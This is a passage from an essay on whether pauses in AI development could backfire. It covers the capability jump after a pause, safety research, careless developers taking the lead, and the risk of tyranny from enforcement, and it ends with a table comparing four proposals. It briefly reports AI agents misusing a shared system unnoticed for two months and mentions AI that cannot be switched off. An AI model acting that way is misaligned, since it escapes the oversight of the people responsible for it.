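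Rules attached to a halt could lower r. Belrose expects governments to require approval for safety experiments that might also make models more capable. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raises a similar worry about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for banning the development of superintelligence and the publication of some AI research. Safety and capability research overlap, the post points out, and it quotes Soares as saying in 2023 that some work on understanding models should eventually be closed. One commenter replied that governments would mostly need to classify work on algorithms, model designs and hardware, and that military scientists already share results within a secret academic system. Such a system could keep research going, but it would shut out many of the independent scientists who are supposed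 to use a pause to form their judgements.

Alexander describes a "surgical" pause that would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study. This would make r as large as possible. But it requires someone to recognise that moment, a weakness it shares with any halt that waits for a failed test.

### Careless developers in the lead

A pause that binds only some developers would shrink their lead over the others, and the most careful developers are probably the most likely to comply. Belrose expected the researchers who care least about safety to take jobs at companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the agreement would try to attract investors while the pause lasted.

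Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how different the developers are. Suppose that the first dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful developer builds it and a 30% chance if a careless one does. If careful developers win the race 80% of the time, the total risk is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

Now suppose that a pause halves the careful developers' risk to 5% but lowers their probability of winning to q. The total risk becomes 5q + 30(1 − q) per cent, which is below 14% only if q is above 64%. If q is lower than that, the pause does harm. If careless developers were only slightly worse, with a 12% risk, the pause would help if q were above about 23%.

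There is little evidence about how much more careful the leading companies are than their rivals, or how long their lead is. PauseAI acknowledges that people worried about AI risks founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and calls this lucky "in a way". But OpenAI failed to notice its agents' misuse of a shared system for two months, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. The difference between careful and careless companies may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2023, which weakens the objection that a pause would backfire. On the other hand, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, so a two-year national pause would probably erase it.

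A leader could limit the danger by pausing for less time than its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West stops for just under two years. Nobody knows either figure that precisely, and supporters recommend generous margins. Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a more moderate position of helping responsible companies stay in the race and acting once the threat is clearer.

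PauseAI's answer is a treaty with penalties for countries that refuse to comply, from economic sanctions to military intervention in extreme cases. It concedes that a national pause might be worse than none if it let "potentially worse actors" build AGI first, yet it wants individual countries to pause now. A national pause might serve as a stop-gap until a treaty is ready, but Belrose replied in the comments on her essay that calling it a stop-gap doesn't make a global pause more likely to follow. PauseAI hopes to avoid a bad compromise by stating its demands clearly and consistently, but that may not be enough, because legislators decide which parts of a proposal to adopt.

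The prospect of a ban could also make companies race harder before it begins. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* warns, without offering evidence, that some companies would treat a likely ban as seriously as a rival about to win. A commenter, also without offering evidence, thought that companies might instead behave more carefully to persuade legislators that no ban was needed. The commenter also thought that any recklessness would at least happen while models were weaker.

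Under a worldwide ban, the careless developer would have to work in secret. The same commenter expected fewer secret projects under a well-enforced moratorium, because they would struggle to gather resources, but accepted that a badly enforced one could make it easier for such a project to win. Whether a ban would backfire therefore depends largely on how much hardware superintelligence needs. If a small group could build it on a few dozen chips, a ban would mostly remove that group's competitors.

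### The power to enforce a halt

Belrose considers permanent tyranny an existential catastrophe, and fears that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium would make it much more likely. The danger grows with time, because as training gets cheaper, inspectors would eventually have to enter people's homes.

Alexander thinks it is "silly" to worry that a ban would lead to a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by being too weak. He expects people to abandon a ban once it affects their laptops and gaming computers. That is plausible, but it raises the overhang problem again, because if a ban collapsed after decades, developers could use all the hardware and methods that had built up. According to Alexander's account of the debate, Matthew Barnett also thought an indefinite pause would force a choice between a disastrous collapse and ever harsher enforcement.

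David Manheim, who favoured a pause, replied to Belrose that no arms treaty had yet led to global tyranny, and that even imperfect treaties usually do some good. The record of arms treaties is reassuring about inspections of factories and military sites, but it is less useful for judging a ban on work that anyone could eventually do at home, because no arms treaty has had to control such work.

The objection has continued since the 2023 debate. In *AI Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. He adds that keeping AI in few hands makes shocks "much more sudden". He would rather strengthen institutions such as a free press. A free press may help a society recover from fraud or propaganda,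 but it would offer little protection against an AI system that nobody can switch off.

AI may concentrate power even without a pause. According to Alexander, Quintin Pope argued in the debate that AI gives dictators and corporations servants more loyal than people, and lets them turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently. The power to forbid training should therefore be compared with the power of whoever builds the most capable AI. An agency that can only refuse permission seems less dangerous than an organisation that owns the world's only superintelligence. PauseAI rejects the MAGIC proposal, which would put all advanced development in one organisation, because it would create a single point of failure. This criticism applies more to MIRI's plan, which ends with a single global project.

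Suppose that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. If a pause reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6%, it would do net harm only if enforcing it raised the chance of tyranny by more than four percentage points. Any tyranny the pause prevented by keeping powerful AI from a dictator would count in its favour. Nobody can reliably estimate these numbers, but a two-year pause enforced at a few thousand data centres seems unlikely to add four points. A pause that lasted for generations and required enforcement in people's homes might.

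Limits on hardware could make enforcement less intrusive. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that chips are the only physical choke point in the supply of AI. Inspectors can watch a few factories instead of everyone who owns a computer. Slower progress in chips would also delay the day when a home computer could train a dangerous model, although better algorithms would still bring it closer.

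### How the objections apply to four proposals

| Proposal | Jump afterwards | Safety research | Careless developers | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter of 2023: six months, worldwide, training only | About 2.2 times | Little effect | Labs that refused would gain up to six months | Very little if voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: United States, until a department is ready, training only | 25 times if it takes two years | American researchers keep existing models | Foreign companies gain the whole period | One federal department |
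| Miotti's treaty: long, worldwide, training only | Very large if it collapses | Loses even existing models above 10^24 FLOP | Secret projects and countries outside it | An international agency |
| MIRI's draft: decades, worldwide, hardware and research too | Smaller, because members can cap chip production | Keeps existing models but restricts some publication | Secret projects and countries outside it | The United States and China, each with a veto |

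The jumps assume fivefold yearly growth in available compute and leave out better algorithms.

Changing a pause proposal to answer one objection often strengthens another. Making a national pause global protects careful developers from foreign rivals, but it requires someone with the power to inspect every country. A short pause requires less of that power and leads to a smaller jump in AI capabilities when it ends, but it may end before researchers have learned enough. Limiting hardware as well reduces the jump however long the pause lasts. The case for these limits is strongest in a long pause, because the jump would otherwise be larger, but that is also when they would most burden ordinary users of chips.

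Belrose's objections apply most strongly to a long national pause on training alone, the kind she expected governments to choose. They apply much less to a worldwide halt of about two years that also froze the stock of chips. Under such a halt, only better algorithms would cause a jump in capabilities, and the halt would end long before inspectors needed to enter people's homes. However, two years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and governments would have to decide at the end whether to resume anyway.
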